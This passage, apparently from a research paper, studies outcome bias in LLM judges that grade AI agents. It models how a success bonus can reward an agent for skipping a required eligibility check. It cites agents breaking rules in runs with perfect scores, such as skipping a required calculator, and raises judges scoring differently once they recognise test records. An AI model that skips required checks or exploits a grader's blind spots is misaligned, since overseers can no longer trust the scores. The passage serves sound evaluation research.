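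These percentages are not directly comparable, because a wasted click and an unauthorised refund both count as faults. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores. In 449 of the 723 violations it reports, the agent messaged the customer and called a tool at the same time. In another 11, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. A judge that overlooks a simultaneous message and tool call after a success does little harm, but overlooking a skipped safety check would be much worse.

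Some disagreement also comes from measuring the outcome poorly. About a third of Sahoo and colleagues' Lucky Passes were partial fixes that passed because the tests were incomplete. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, grading only the final reply overstated four systems' success rates by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with also checking their actions and the state of the software. Some of those extra successes were probably failures that the reply did not reveal.

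We have less evidence on how often sound work fails. *OpenClawBench* (2026) warns annotators not to assume that a failed run means the agent made a mistake, since a tool may have been unavailable or the task ambiguous. Rosset and colleagues' verifier passed more web runs on process than on outcome, which suggests that sound work commonly fails on websites. However, the verifier knew how the runs had ended when it judged the process.

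### What the bias does in training

A simplified model shows how outcome bias could affect an agent trained on a judge's scores. Let

score = *q* + *b* × *o*

where *q* is step quality, *b* is the bonus for success, and *o* is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The model assumes that the bonus is the same for every step. Some systems include such a term deliberately. Sahoo and colleagues sort runs into tiers with a second version of their score, in which passing is worth 10 points out of 100.

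Suppose sound steps deserve 9 points and succeed 90% of the time, while careless steps deserve 3 and succeed 60% of the time. The average difference between their scores is

(9 + 0.9*b*) − (3 + 0.6*b*) = 6 + 0.3*b*

so the outcome term favours sound steps on average. But it also adds luck to individual scores. The added variance is

*b*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the success rate for that kind of step. With a bonus of two points, this is 0.36 for sound steps and 0.96 for careless ones.

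Whether the bonus helps overall depends on how well the judge can already tell the steps apart. If repeated scores of the same record have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average difference divided by the noise in a single comparison is

(6 + 0.3*b*) / √(2 × 0.6² + 0.33*b*²)

where 0.33 is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two kinds of step. The ratio is 7.1 without a bonus and 4.6 with a bonus of two points, so the biased judge would need about 2.3 times as many runs to distinguish the steps equally well. For a poor judge that scores sound steps only half a point higher than careless ones, the same bonus raises the ratio from 0.59 to 0.77. The bonus that maximises the ratio is about 0.1 points for the first judge and 1.3 for the second. A judge that reads steps well therefore has little to gain from the outcome, while a poor one may need it.

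This benefit disappears when carelessness doesn't reduce success. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time whether or not it runs a required check, the outcome term adds 0.9*b* on average in both cases, so it doesn't discourage skipping the check. The skipped calculator calls in *Willful Disobedience* were in runs with perfect outcome scores, so an outcome bonus would not have penalised them either.

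If skipping the check raises the success rate, the outcome term rewards skipping. Suppose the eligibility tool sometimes times out, and skipping it raises the success rate from 90% to 95%. A two-point bonus for success then gives skipping an average advantage of 0.1 points. That advantage hardly matters if the judge deducts six points for the skipped check, but it would outweigh the deduction if the judge usually missed the skip and deducted only 0.05 points on average.

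A judge that penalizes faults only after a failure could do much more damage. Suppose it always gives a completed check 9 points, but gives a skipped check 9 after a success and 3 after a failure. A constant *b* can't describe this judge, because the outcome changes its score only when the check is skipped. If runs that skip the check succeed 95% of the time, the skipped check averages 8.7 points, so the average penalty for skipping is 0.3 points instead of the 6 it gives after a failure.

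Combining process and outcome can still work well in some kinds of training. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses, giving no reward for a wrong choice and at least 1 for a correct one, with a bonus if the explanation resembled a human critique. This worked better than rewarding the choice alone. Withholding the bonus after a wrong choice was reasonable because wrong choices nearly always came with flawed explanations. At the refund desk, the same rule would give no reward for a sound refund whenever the bank had a random fault.

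### Do results from constructed pairs carry over?

Developers might object that constructed pairs give too much weight to rare combinations, such as a careless step that succeeds. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this combination is common in at least some agent tasks. Where it is rare, the tester can reweight the results. If a judge's outcome sensitivity is 1 point for sound steps and 2 points for careless ones, the average is 1.5 in a test with equal numbers of each. At a desk where 10% of steps are careless, it would be

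0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 points

This calculation assumes that the steps in the test resemble those at the desk, which is harder to defend. Written tasks are usually short, and a judge may read all seven steps of a script carefully but rely more on the ending when a run has 64. The test would then understate the bias, unless the ending stands out enough in a short record to offset this. Starting from real runs reduces the problem. An and colleagues removed evidence from genuine investigations, and a tester could similarly keep a long run intact and change only what happens after its last action.

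Injected faults also differ from an agent's own mistakes, and Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught the agent's own mistakes less often than the injected faults. Each injected fault breaks one rule at one step, whereas a real mistake often leads to others. Some injected faults also leave an extra clue. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded the full order total, but the reply gave the smaller authorised amount because it came from the correct run. When a real model ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had refunded.

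These differences mainly affect how well the judge detects faults. An unrealistic fault is present under both endings, so it cannot create outcome sensitivity, but it can change the size of the effect. A judge may score a run with an obvious fault 3 under either ending, but score a run with a subtle fault 8 after a success and 5 after a failure because the fault is harder to identify. A test with only obvious faults would miss this bias. A better test would take successful τ-bench runs in which the agent broke a rule by itself, then give each a second ending in which a random fault undoes the result, so that both versions contain the agent's own mistake.

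A judge might also recognise that a record comes from a test and score it more carefully. There is little evidence on whether this affects outcome bias. An and colleagues did not label their synthetic records as synthetic, but did not measure whether the judge could tell. A tester could make two copies of a matched pair, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 001", and one with realistic details. If the judge's outcome sensitivity is 0.2 points in the first and 1.5 in the second, pairs with signs of a test make the judge look fairer than it is.

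The most direct way to check whether results carry over is to test several judges on both scripted pairs and real runs with altered endings. Suppose three judges have sensitivities of 0.2, 1 and 2 points on the scripts, and 0.5, 1.8 and 3 on the real runs. The judges rank in the same order on both, so a developer could use the scripts to choose one. But all three are more biased on the real runs, so a developer who wanted to correct existing scores would need the figures from those runs.
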